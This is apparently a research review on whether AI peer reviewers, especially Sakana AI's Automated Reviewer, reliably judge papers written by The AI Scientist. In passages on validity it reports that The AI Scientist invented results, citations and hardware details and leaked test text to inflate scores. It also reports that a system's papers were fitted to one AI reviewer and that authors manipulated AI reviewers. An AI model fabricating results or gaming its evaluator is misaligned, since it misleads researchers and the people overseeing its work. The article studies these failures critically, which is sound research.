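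King and Worthington report that the AI reviews ranked higher than the human ones in 87% to 100% of pairs, both overall and in every area examined, such as methods, framing and use of sources. The AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate and contained no fabricated sources. The main ranking used the reviews alone, but GPT-5.5 still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs when it also had the manuscript. Three former journal editors, who did not know which reviews were AI-generated, also preferred the AI reviews in a large majority of their 30 judgements. Those judgements covered only ten pairs, so they are a weak check on the AI judge.

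The low error rate is hard to reconcile with the 45-scientist study, in which AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human. Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model, may simply make fewer mistakes. The papers also differed. Many in the scientists' study came with long supplements and code, where a model could lose track of details. An AI judge may also miss some errors that a specialist would notice. For example, GPT-5.5 might well accept a demand for more data from a CERN experiment as reasonable. Having specialists rate a sample of the rapidPeer criticisms would help settle this.

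Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, calls King and Worthington's methodology flawed. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, accepts the study as a limited demonstration that AI reviews can help improve papers, but argues that deciding what to publish still takes an accountable editor. The study's design supports Turner's distinction, because RapidPeer instructs its reviewers to help the author and not to focus on whether the paper meets a particular standard, which leaves no verdicts to compare. King and Worthington also did not measure whether the papers improved after revision.

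Earlier comparisons of human and AI reviews at journals gave mixed results. King and Worthington cite two from 2026. Rajakumar and colleagues found that human reviewers of 119 articles in *BMJ Open* raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. Zancanaro and colleagues had two editors at a cardiology journal rate reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which were AI-written. The editors scored Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human reviewers on five of seven criteria. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies used different journals, products and measures, and an editor can
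 give a review higher marks than one that makes more points.

The models whose versions are known in these studies, from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.8, are all newer than o4-mini, and most had tools that the Automated Reviewer lacks. The results are good evidence that AI can write useful reviews, but only indirect evidence about the Automated Reviewer's reviews.

### Sakana's design beside later reviewers

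Two studies include a reviewer from The AI Scientist-v2, the 2025 release of the template-free system, but run it on models other than o4-mini. They therefore test Sakana's design but not the exact program in the *Nature* study.

In *ScholarPeer*, Goyal, Parmar and colleagues (2026) introduce a reviewer built at Google that searches the literature, looks for missing comparisons and questions the paper's claims before writing its review. They compared it with other systems on 1,786 ICLR submissions from 2020 to 2025, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. The judge also scored each review from 1 to 10, where 5 means the review is as good as the strongest points made by any of the paper's human reviewers.

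| Reviewer | Content score (1–10) | Correlation with human rankings of papers | Comparisons won by ScholarPeer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReviewer-14B, a model trained on reviews | 3.89 | 0.36 | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 4.52 | 0.31 | 74.1% |
| Sakana's design on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.60 | 0.37 | 64.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 4.50 | 0.37 | 73.0% |
| Sakana's design on Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.38 | 0.38 | 81.3% |
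| Stanford Agentic Reviewer (50 papers) | 5.89 | no scores given | 54.0% |
| ScholarPeer | 6.12 | 0.43 | – |

Sakana's design made little difference to the content score, raising it slightly with Claude and lowering it slightly with Gemini. In this test, the quality of the criticisms depended mostly on the underlying model. ScholarPeer's lead over the Stanford reviewer is too small to mean much with only 50 papers.

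The table also shows that DeepReviewer-14B ranked papers more like human reviewers than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, but its criticisms were clearly worse, so a test based only on scores would have favored the weaker reviewer.

Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*, used a similar test on 650 ICLR papers and gave Sakana's design web search. On constructive value, their reviewer beat the Gemini 3.1 Pro version of Sakana's design in 84.5% of comparisons and lost 12.1%. On technical accuracy, it won 50.2% and lost 22.3%, and the rest were ties. ScholarPeer's results against the same version show the same pattern. Sakana's design seems to fall behind mainly on the usefulness of its advice, and less on the correctness of its criticisms. Goyal and colleagues give the example of Sakana's design making a generic request for "complexity analysis" where ScholarPeer would name a specific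 dataset or control experiment. They also found that Sakana's design was occasionally better at catching contradictions within a paper, such as impossible probability ratios.

In both studies, the developers of the winning system ran the test and relied mainly on an AI judge. Goyal and colleagues checked their AI judge against human experts, who also preferred ScholarPeer, but this check covered only 20 papers per competitor.

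### Should an AI reviewer imitate people?

Beel and colleagues ask whether AI peer review should copy human reviewers or offer something more systematic. The answer affects how to judge an automated reviewer that rejects a paper the conference accepted. The rejection is an error if the goal is to imitate human reviewers, but if the goal is a systematic check, the reviewer may have found a flaw that the committee missed.

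Imitating human reviewers has practical advantages. It is easy to test because thousands of their decisions are public, whereas experts spent 469 hours rating the criticisms of 82 papers. Human reviewers also know which shortcuts a field accepts and which demands are unreasonable, and the AI reviewers in Kim and colleagues' study failed most often on these points. Predicting what reviewers would do is the right task if the question is whether a paper would get through peer review.

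One reason to judge reviews by an independent standard is that human reviewers are inconsistent. A program that perfectly copied one committee would also copy the decisions that came down to luck. A program judged only on its agreement with people would also get no credit for noticing what they overlook. In the 45-scientist study, 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms had no human counterpart, and about 82% of those were correct. A program can also check every equation and, if it has the code, every script, which few people have time to do. One scientist in the study admitted to not reading the code regularly because it takes too long.

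A reviewer can apply a stricter standard systematically and still not be very helpful if it treats every small omission as a serious fault. Both the AAAI respondents and the 45 scientists complained about this. Someone also has to decide how much each fault matters. Kim and colleagues propose judging AI and human reviews alike on correctness, significance and evidence, without treating either as the correct answer. Under this approach, AI reviews don't get credit just for resembling human ones, but experts still decide what is important.

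Sakana AI has used its reviewer for both purposes. Imitation is the right standard for predicting whether a paper would pass peer review, and the validation in *Nature* tests how well the reviewer meets it. The content of the reviews matters more for finding out whether The AI Scientist's research is improving, and nobody has tested that for the o4-mini version. Such a test would be practical. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study spent about 4.3 hours per paper, rating around 35 criticisms of each, so checking the Automated Reviewer's criticisms of 50 papers should take no more than about 215 hours.

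## Whether agreement on human papers carries over to AI-written papers

Sakana AI's group validated the Automated Reviewer on papers written by people and then used it to grade papers written by The AI Scientist. Doing so assumes that the program's verdicts match what a human committee would decide about as often on The AI Scientist's papers as on papers by people. The ICLR results can't test this assumption. Using the scores to measure quality also assumes that a score of 4, for example, means the same quality whoever wrote the paper.

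### How the premise could fail

Clear prose, a complete structure and a full reference list take a person time and knowledge, so in human papers they tend to accompany careful work. A language model can produce all three easily. Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for AI-led research, automatically checked the references in 253 submissions and flagged at least one as possibly invented in 142 of them (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*).

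The AI Scientist can also easily make confident claims that its results don't support. In "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising", it described a change from 0.090 to 0.093 on one dataset as a "3.3% improvement", although lower values were better. Lu and colleagues list this among the paper's faults.

A toy model shows how a reviewer could pass a test on human papers and still fail on AI papers. Suppose its score mixes a paper's quality q with its polish p, both measured in standard deviations from the average human paper:

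score = 0.3q + 0.7p

Suppose quality and polish correlate at 0.6 among human papers, and the score gives polish more than twice as much weight as quality. The score still correlates with quality at 0.79. If polish varies just as much among AI papers but is unrelated to quality, that correlation drops to 0.39, and the scores become a poor guide to which AI paper is better.

Alternatively, every AI paper might be equally polished, one standard deviation above the human average. The scores would then rank AI papers perfectly against each other but all be too high. An AI paper one standard deviation below average in quality would score 0.4, while human papers of that quality would average −0.72 and the average human paper would score 0.

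The share of good papers also affects how often the reviewer's acceptances are right, even if its error rates carry over unchanged. Suppose 50 of 1,000 AI papers deserve a place at ICLR. With the error rates from the 2025 test, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 42 of those and 494 of the other 950, so only 8% of its acceptances would be right, compared with 56% in the ICLR test. The true figure might be higher, because very weak papers should be easier to reject than the typical ICLR rejection.

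### The three workshop papers

The *Nature* study includes one direct test of whether agreement on human papers carries over to AI-written papers. Reviewers for the ICBINB workshop judged 43 papers, including three hand-picked papers by The AI Scientist. The reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-generated but not which ones. One of the three scored 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, and the other two fell below it. The successful paper reported that a penalty meant to help neural networks recombine what they had learned did not work.

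The Automated Reviewer and the group's own researchers also judged the three papers.

| Judge | Standard applied | Papers above the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop reviewers | Workshop | 1 of 3 |
| Automated Reviewer, original prompt | Conference | 0 of 3 |
| Automated Reviewer, recalibrated prompt | Workshop | 1 of 3 (the same paper) |
| The group's researchers | Workshop | 1 of 3 |
| The group's researchers | Conference | 0 of 3 |

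The three rejections at conference level are weak evidence that the program does not give AI-written papers a large boost. It rejected only 48% of the 2025 papers that ICLR had rejected, so it would reject three such papers in a row about 11% of the time. A large boost would make three rejections even less likely, unless the papers were much weaker than typical ICLR rejections. A simpler explanation for the rejections is that these were short workshop papers and the prompt asked for a judgement by the standards of a top conference.

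The result after recalibration is weaker evidence than it looks. In the design tests, o4-mini accepted 32% of papers when prompted to reject if unsure, and 92% when prompted to accept if unsure. Since adjusting the prompt can change how many papers pass by this much, the result is informative mainly because of which paper passed. Choosing one of the three papers at random would have picked the right one a third of the time.

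It also matters whether the group changed the prompt before or after it knew the human scores, because people who know those scores can keep adjusting the prompt until the program agrees with them. Lu and colleagues don't say when they made the change. The human scores appeared in Sakana AI's post *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), which was already online when the company updated it on 7 April 2025. OpenAI released o4-mini on 16 April. If the o4-mini version gave the workshop verdicts, the group almost certainly recalibrated it after the human scores were public.

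The group could have run an earlier version of the reviewer before the scores came in. The supplement's description of the paper as "ultimately accepted" is only weak evidence of this, and the 2025 post doesn't mention an Automated Reviewer verdict. Without a dated record, the match can't count as a prediction.

Lu and colleagues describe the recalibrated reviewer's verdicts only for their own three AI-written papers. The workshop received 40 other papers. With the organisers' permission, the group could have run the reviewer on those too, and checked whether it agreed with the human scores and whether it treated the AI-written papers differently.

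The human verdict is also somewhat uncertain. The group withdrew the paper after review, as it had agreed beforehand, so the organisers never wrote a meta-review. Sakana AI acknowledged that the organisers could in theory have rejected the paper, though they later said they would very probably have accepted it. One of the reviewers who gave it a 6 reported a confidence of 2 out of 5, meaning that they had quite likely misunderstood central parts of the paper.

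### The group's own review

The group's researchers reviewed the three papers as if for the main ICLR conference. They gave the successful paper a 4 (borderline reject) by conference standards and a 5 (borderline accept) by workshop standards. They found the idea interesting but complained that the paper never explained why the penalty should work. The paper also credited a well-known type of network to a 2016 textbook instead of its inventors, and interpreted its results too confidently. The researchers also inspected the code and found problems that a reviewer with only the PDF could not have seen.

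This review is consistent with the Automated Reviewer's verdicts, but the reviewers knew that their own system had written the papers. Their account of the other two papers also changed. Sakana AI wrote in the 2025 post that the papers "may qualify" for the workshop track, without singling one out. Lu and colleagues had concluded by the time of the *Nature* paper that only one met the workshop standard.

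### The 2024 reviewer on AI-generated manuscripts

The GPT-4o version rejected all seven AI-generated manuscripts that Beel and colleagues gave it, but this is weak evidence about how it treats machine-written text, because it was also very strict with human papers. In the 2024 tests, it accepted only 4% of the papers that ICLR had rejected. At that rate, it would reject seven such papers in a row about 75% of the time.

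These manuscripts also lacked the polish that might mislead a reviewer. They had a median of five citations, and some had missing figures, repeated sections or the placeholder "Conclusions Here". A program that rejects such papers could still overrate the cleaner ones that later versions of The AI Scientist produce.

### The effect of confident wording

In *Style over Substance*, Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested two of the surface cues directly. They took 504 papers from ICLR 2026, half accepted and half rejected, and had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each one in several styles while keeping the content the same. One pair of versions differed in how confident the wording was, and another in whether the English had features typical of native or non-native writers, without added grammatical errors. Six language models then reviewed each version separately.

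Confident wording made a significant difference to the scores from all six models, while native-sounding English made no significant difference to any. The effect of confident wording was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored the confident version higher for 40% of papers and the cautious version higher for 6%. With an accept threshold of 4.5, it accepted only the confident version for 21% of papers and only the cautious version for 2.8%. The effect was much smaller for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which gave average scores of 3.6 to the confident versions and 3.5 to the cautious ones.

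Most of this seems to be a penalty for caution. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedging expressions, such as "may" or "appears to", per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. All six models scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3, an open model from Google, scored the confident versions significantly above them. A confidently worded AI paper would therefore gain little over a typical human paper, and more over an unusually cautious one.

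Some of the penalty may be reasonable, because a hedge can show how strongly the author believes a claim. In an automatic check of factual consistency, the cautious versions matched the originals less closely than any other rewrite did. Part of the difference disappeared when Vasu and colleagues removed the hedging and emphasis.

### AI papers against human papers

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the premise on a larger scale. Its current version uses reviewers from 2026. The researchers took 100 human-written ICLR papers on ten topics and had two DeepSeek models write a matching paper for each, using the same keywords. The models made up results instead of running experiments, and the researchers capped each claimed improvement at the size reported in the matching human paper.

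Each reviewing model played three reviewers and an area chair, with a simulated author reply. A paper needed an average score of 6 to be accepted.

| Reviewing model | Average score, human papers | Average score, AI papers | Accepted, human papers | Accepted, AI papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 47% | 71% |

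The score gaps are small, between 0.14 and 0.33 points, but many papers were close to the threshold, so acceptance rates changed by 9 to 24 percentage points.

Li and colleagues first validated their reviewers on human papers, much as Sakana AI's group did. GPT-5.5 matched ICLR's decision on 80 of 100 papers, although leaving out papers with middling scores made the test easier. Despite its good agreement on human papers, the same model preferred papers with invented results.

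To find out whether people shared the AI reviewers' preference for AI papers, Li and colleagues chose the 15 pairs in which the AI paper had the largest lead. Two annotators with graduate training in computer science judged each pair without knowing who had written which paper. They preferred the human paper in 17 of 30 judgements and the AI paper in 10, with three ties. A split that uneven would occur by chance about a quarter of the time, so it doesn't establish that people prefer the human papers. But the annotators mostly disagreed with the AI reviewers on these pairs. Some disagreement was expected, since picking the largest gaps also picks the pairs where luck had helped the AI paper.

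Style seems to explain part of the preference for AI papers. When a language model reworded 40% of the text in human papers without changing the results, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. This increase is as large as the AI papers' advantage with two of the three reviewers, although some of the rewording may have made the papers clearer.

The study also found a bias that could have affected the workshop papers. Human-written papers about the failures or risks of AI methods scored 0.31 to 0.48 points lower than papers proposing new methods that human reviewers had scored the same. ICBINB collects negative results, so the Automated Reviewer might have marked its papers down for their subject. But among the AI-written papers in the study, scores rose with the number of negative words in the abstract, so the direction of the bias is unclear.

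### Human and AI verdicts at Agents4Science

Agents4Science required an AI system to be the main author of every paper. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored the 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went on to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews, and the organisers accepted 48.

| AI reviewer | Average score, all 253 papers | Average distance from the human score, 79 papers |
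|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

All three models had the same prompt, which the organisers had tuned on human-written ICLR papers, but they disagreed widely about AI-written papers. Gemini called one of these papers "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", but the human expert suspected that its experiments were unfinished or that it reported only the favourable results.

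The three models together also seem to have been too generous. Gemini's scores can't exceed 6, so if nearly all its errors were on the high side, the experts' average was at most about 3.3. Every paper the experts saw had averaged at least 4 from the AI reviewers. Part of that gap comes from selecting the papers with the highest scores, since those scores are usually partly due to luck.

This doesn't show that the models favoured AI-written text, because there were no human-written papers to compare. The organisers had also tuned the prompt to make AI and human scores rise and fall together, which doesn't correct for leniency towards all papers. GPT-5's small distance from the experts' scores doesn't prove good judgement either, because a program that gave every paper a 3 could have done about as well if the experts' scores were close together.

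Bianchi and colleagues have made the papers and reviews public, so anyone could run the o4-mini version of the Automated Reviewer on the same 79 papers. That would give 26 times as many comparisons with human reviewers as the workshop did.

### Papers from the reviewer's own model family

Earlier studies cited by Vasu and colleagues found that language models used as judges prefer text from their own model family. This concern applies here because OpenAI made both o4-mini and several of the models inside The AI Scientist. In the template-free version, o3 proposes the ideas and criticises the code, GPT-4o checks the figures, and a reasoning model such as o1 writes the manuscript. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 writes the code by default, but the Automated Reviewer never reads the code and mostly reads prose written by an OpenAI model.

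The available results don't suggest that AI reviewers strongly favor papers written by their own model family. In Li and colleagues' study, DeepSeek models wrote all the AI papers, yet DeepSeek's reviewer gave them an advantage of 0.17 points, about half the 0.33 points GPT-5.5 gave them. At Agents4Science, 62.5% of the accepted papers credited a GPT model as an author, about twice the share for Claude or Gemini, and GPT-5 was the harshest reviewer. But Bianchi and colleagues don't break down the scores by author, so GPT-5 could have been harsh overall and still less harsh on papers by GPT models.

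The group's own results also count against a strong preference for OpenAI's prose. Both versions of the Automated Reviewer run on OpenAI models, but in the template-based tests Claude 3.5 Sonnet's papers scored higher on average than GPT-4o's in all three research areas, by 0.16 to 0.73 points. Lu and colleagues reached the same ranking when they read the papers themselves. A mild preference could still exist and have made Claude's lead look smaller than it was.

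## Whether a good score means the research is valid

A single score can conflate how well a paper reads, whether its claims follow from the results it reports, and whether those results are true. A result is true in this sense only if the experiment was run as described and measures what the paper says it measures.

A reader who has only the text can judge the writing and most of the reasoning, for example by comparing the conclusions with the tables. The results are harder to check, because a reader can spot a false number only if it contradicts something else in the paper or something they already know. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), which describes a research system built at Google, points out that automated research is prone to errors that don't produce contradictions. Each stage builds on the one before, so the finished paper repeats an early mistake consistently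 and looks coherent.

### Flaws in two papers by The AI Scientist

Lu and colleagues examined the code behind two of their system's papers, so some flaws in these papers are known independently of any review.

One is the successful workshop paper, which tested a penalty meant to help neural networks recombine what they had learned. The networks were LSTMs, which process a sequence one step at a time, and the penalty discouraged large changes between their representations of successive steps. The penalty didn't help, and on arithmetic expressions it sometimes made the results worse.

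The code drew the training and test examples at random from the same function and never checked for duplicates, so about 57% of the test set also appeared in the training set. The group says this could affect the reliability of the results. The overlap is a particular problem here because the paper's main finding is that the penalty made little difference. If the network had memorised the repeated examples both with and without the penalty, the two versions could differ only on the other 43% of the test set. A 10-point difference on new examples would then appear as only 4.3 points on the full test set. Only a rerun with no training examples in the test set would show whether this happened.

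The paper also credited the LSTM to a textbook instead of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who introduced it in 1997, and was unclear about what the penalty applied to. The code penalised changes in the embeddings, the numbers that represent each symbol as it enters the network. Readers could easily think it penalised changes in the hidden state, the network's running memory. The workshop reviewer who gave the paper a 7 described the penalty that way and called the idea interesting.

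The other paper, "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising", is the one with the published automated review. The group compared the paper's main numbers with the experiment logs and found that they matched exactly. But the network did not fully match the paper's description, which said that one layer expands each two-dimensional point into a larger representation for the branch that handles fine detail. That branch used only the first two of the expanded numbers, so its input was still two-dimensional.

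The AI Scientist also wrote that it had used V100 graphics processors. It had actually used H100s, but had no way of knowing that. It guessed the version of its software library too. As described earlier, it reported the correct numbers for a worse result but called the result an improvement.

| Flaw | Could a reader find it in the text? | Did the published reviews mention it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Workshop paper** | | |
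| Test examples repeated from the training set | No, though a detailed description of the sampling might raise suspicion | No |
| LSTM credited to the wrong source | Yes, with background knowledge | No |
| Embeddings confused with the hidden state | Partly | No, and one reviewer repeated the confusion |
| **"Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising"** | | |
| Layer that expanded nothing | No | No |
| Invented hardware | No | No |
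| Worse result called an improvement | Yes | No |

For the workshop paper, the last column covers the two human reviews in the supplement. For the other paper, it covers the review by the GPT-4o version of the Automated Reviewer.

Lu and colleagues write that the automated review "only partially captured" the true shortcomings, which take some knowledge of the field to identify. Its request for more theory points towards one of them. The AI-generated paper attributes the method's success to separating overall shape from fine detail, but Lu and colleagues suspect that the two branches simply specialise in different inputs, as in the known mixture-of-experts design. They also credit the review with the question about the expanding layer, but that question is not among the four in the published output, so it may come from another run.

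The reviewer had no way to detect the invented hardware, but it could have caught the false improvement from the text alone, since that only required comparing two numbers for which lower was better. Giving the reviewer more material would not prevent that kind of oversight.

Even a published code excerpt can be hard to check against a description. The excerpt the group printed for this paper does not contain the error the group describes, because the layer turns two numbers into 256 and the branch receives all of them. The excerpt also modifies a different network from the one in the printed template. It may therefore not be the code that produced the results.

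### Human reviewers see only the paper too

The group defends its text-only reviewer by arguing that human reviewers also normally judge the finished paper. Human reviewers do miss the same kinds of flaw, both at the workshop and at main conferences. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that at least 53 papers at NeurIPS 2025, about 1% of the total, cited works that do not exist. Each had passed three to five expert reviewers. Another analysis found more than 50 invented citations in papers under review at ICLR 2026, and reviewers had rated some of those papers 8 out of 10.

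Still, reading only the paper works better for human research than for AI-generated research, because reviewers can usually assume that human authors ran the experiments they report. Those authors know what they did, and inventing results could end their careers.

The results in a paper by The AI Scientist may not be real. In 2024, Lu and colleagues instructed the system to use only real results and citations, but early versions made up whole tables of results when they lacked the data. More explicit prompting reduced the problem, though Lu and colleagues say the system still occasionally invents results or experimental details. In language-modelling experiments, it sometimes gave the model access to the text it was supposed to predict, which produced deceptively good scores. They recommend against taking the scientific content of its papers at face value, but a reviewer with only the PDF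 mostly has to.

A short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a share v of papers report valid results, and a reviewer accepts a share a of the valid papers and a share b of the invalid ones. The share of accepted papers that are valid is then

va / [va + (1 − v)b]

If nothing in the text reveals the flaws, and the papers are otherwise similar, the reviewer accepts valid and invalid papers equally often. Then a equals b and the formula reduces to v, so acceptance adds no information about validity. If 95% of human papers and 60% of AI papers were valid, the same percentages of accepted papers would be valid. An accepted AI paper would then be much less likely to be valid than an accepted human paper, even though the reviewer treated both groups the same way.

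### Tests with planted errors

Whether a and b are equal depends on how many flaws AI reviewers notice. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026), a Science News article, reports on the problem of missed flaws. Several research groups have measured it by planting errors in real papers. In the AAAI test described earlier, a single-prompt review caught 43% of planted errors.

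Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and involved citations, numbers, mathematics or general problems such as a mismatch between methods and results. For some of the twelve reviewers, the table shows the percentage of errors each found in the astrophysics papers. The short prompt was a single sentence asking for a referee report, and the long one was 978 lines of instructions.

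| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 4 | 13 | 2 | 27 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 9 | 56 | 33 | 49 | 37 |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 22 | 80 | 74 | 67 | 61 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 21 | 79 | 55 | 58 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with tools, detailed prompt | 27 | 91 | 71 | 56 | 61 |
| Skepthical, the researchers' own system | 47 | 80 | 74 | 82 | 71 |

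With the same short prompt, the three models differed by almost 50 points. Tools helped Claude most with mathematics and numbers, where it could run code to check the paper. Skepthical did best on citations because it always retrieves the cited papers and compares them with the claims. It lost that advantage on the machine learning papers, where the models seemed to know the literature better. GPT-5.5 with the long prompt found 81% of all errors in those papers. Most systems had false alarm rates below 10%.

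The test also included two small models that other researchers had trained specifically to review papers. Neither found more than 3% of the errors in either field, although one had been trained on about 79,000 human reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS. Its small size may explain much of the failure, but the result shows that a model can learn to write reviews like people's without learning to find mistakes.

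Zubeldia and colleagues used AI judges to decide whether a review had found an error, and checked the judges against a human on only one paper. They did not test o4-mini, the model that the Automated Reviewer uses.

In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) had four current models review 200 articles published in 2026 by 20 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of the reviews, even though the articles had already passed peer review. When Hamroun planted one serious flaw in the methods or statistics of each article, the models caught between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. A reviewer can therefore give a paper a low score and still miss its main problem.

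These tests probably overstate how often AI reviewers would catch flaws like those in the workshop paper. A planted error usually conflicts with the rest of the paper or with a cited source, because everything around it is still correct, but the duplicated test examples in the workshop paper didn't conflict with anything.

### Fabricated papers and inflated scores

A fully fabricated paper is a harder test, since its author can make every part consistent. The earlier study by Li and colleagues found that AI reviewers preferred papers with invented results to papers written by humans. *BadScientist* (2025) also reports high acceptance rates for fabricated papers. Its AI reviewers often raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still recommended accepting it.

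That study also made detecting fabricated papers part of the task, and the models did little better than chance. In one set-up, o4-mini flagged none of the fabricated papers and 8% of the others. OpenAI's o3 flagged 82% of the fabricated papers, but also 45% of the others. The Automated Reviewer uses o4-mini with a different prompt, so its results could differ, but the NeurIPS form has no question about whether the experiments took place.

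Authors can also manipulate AI reviewers. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) found that authors could raise the scores AI reviewers gave both human-written and AI-generated papers, including scores for soundness, without changing the science.

Scores can become inflated without any intention to deceive if a system revises its papers to satisfy a particular reviewer. ScientistTwo, a later research system from Google, revises its papers to satisfy ScholarPeer, the AI reviewer discussed earlier, by running further experiments and rewriting the draft after each review. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) report in *ScientistTwo* how 49 of the system's papers scored at each stage, including with the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which was not used in the revisions.

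| Stage | ScholarPeer score | Stanford score | Accepted by ScholarPeer | Accepted by Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 5.2 | 5.6 | 47% | 49% |
| After one round | 6.9 | 5.8 | 80% | 74% |
| After two rounds | 7.6 | 5.7 | 94% | 69% |

The first round seems to have improved the papers somewhat, since both reviewers accepted more of them. In the second round, only ScholarPeer's ratings rose, which suggests that some of the later gain came from fitting the papers to what ScholarPeer rates highly.

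### Checking the work itself

The alternative to judging the text is to audit the research behind it. Meng and colleagues designed an audit with four checks:

- **Scores:** the auditor reruns the submitted code and compares the result with the paper. The two can differ by 1%, or by three standard deviations of repeated runs if that is larger.
- **Rules:** language models inspect the code for cheating, such as answers written in for known test cases.
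- **References:** software looks up every cited work in scholarly databases to confirm that it exists.
- **Method:** language models compare the paper's description of the method with the code.

Nam and colleagues applied these checks to papers by ScientistTwo, before and after the system corrected its own work.

| Check | Before corrections | After corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Papers whose scores the rerun reproduced | 50 of 50 | 49 of 49 |
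| Papers whose code broke the rules | 1 of 50 | 0 of 49 |
| Invented references | 19 of 1,840 | 0 of 1,814 |
| Papers whose method matched the code | 39 of 50 | 49 of 49 |

The results before correction are more informative than the perfect results afterwards. Before correction, every score was reproducible, but 11 of the 50 papers described a method that did not match the code. The later results are partly built in, because the system checks for and fixes the same problems that the audit measures. It discards papers that break the rules, replaces invented references, and rewrites the method section to fit the code. Comparing the review scores of the 11 mismatched papers with those of the other 39 would directly test whether AI reviewers detect this kind of flaw.

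Meng and colleagues also audited five research systems, including the template-free version of The AI Scientist, on problems such as scheduling database transactions. Each system wrote 15 papers, 12 of which had scores that could be rerun reliably. ScholarPeer then reviewed all the papers.

| System | Scores reproduced | Invented references | Clarity (1–4) | Soundness (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
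| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 196 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| The AI Scientist, template-free | 5 of 12 | 0 of 159 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 42 of 201 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 21 of 222 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 337 | 3.0 | 2.3 |

Four of the seven failures by The AI Scientist had the same cause. The model that wrote the paper had summaries of every stage of the experiments, and it reported a score from a different experiment than the one that produced the final solution. One paper gave a score of 25.39 when the final solution had scored 22.79. In another paper, the same mistake made the reported score too low. Two more failures occurred because a setting differed in the rerun, and the last because the paper reported a different measure.

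The 5 of 12 figure is not an estimate for the papers in the *Nature* study, because the researchers had to rewrite many of The AI Scientist's instructions to make it work on these problems, and they ran it on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also found that the method in its papers matched the code in only 5 of 15 cases, but they attribute part of this to the system's poor fit with the benchmark.

ScholarPeer gave the systems similar clarity scores, but its soundness scores rank them in nearly the same order as the reruns do. So an AI reviewer's soundness score may carry some information about validity, at least when the reviewer can search the literature. But there were only five systems, so the pattern could mean that better systems do most things better. ScholarPeer's most frequent complaints were about missing comparisons and incomplete tests, which a reviewer can see from the text. It also rated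 DeepScientist's papers slightly sounder than The AI Scientist's, although a fifth of DeepScientist's references were invented.

The four checks would still miss several of the known flaws in the two papers by The AI Scientist. Rerunning the workshop paper's code would reproduce both the scores and the duplicates. The textbook wrongly credited with the LSTM would pass the reference check because it exists. No check covers hardware. The layer that expanded nothing might also pass, because the method check fails only papers that describe a fundamentally different algorithm. The score check might catch the worse result that was described as an improvement, since it failed one of DeepScientist's papers for treating a cost as if higher were better.

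AI auditors also raise questionable warnings. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) examined 20 warnings that an auditor had raised about scientific code that passed its tests. Some pointed to real differences between the code and its instructions, while others came from contradictions in the instructions. The study did not establish which warnings marked real defects.

Outsiders can audit only what a system's developers release, and *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, found enough gaps in those releases to propose reporting requirements. Sakana AI's group has its own code and logs, and rerunning papers should be feasible because the template-free mode limits each experiment to one hour. The group could audit a random sample, add a check for duplicated test data, and see whether papers that fail the audit got lower scores from the Automated Reviewer than those that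 pass.

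## Using the scores to compare models and computing budgets

In their *Nature* study, Lu and colleagues used the Automated Reviewer mainly for measurement. They had it score papers that The AI Scientist wrote with different language models and different amounts of computing. Scores were higher with newer models and more computing, and they concluded that The AI Scientist's research is getting better and will keep improving.

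### Scores by release date

The first comparison plots the average score of The AI Scientist's papers against the release date of the model behind them. The chart has 13 labeled points, from GPT-4 in mid-2023 to Gemini 2.5 in mid-2025. Each template-free point averages the scores of six papers (two write-ups of each of three ideas), and each template-based point averages three, one per idea. Much of the trend comes from a narrow area of machine learning, because the template-free experiments used two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA.

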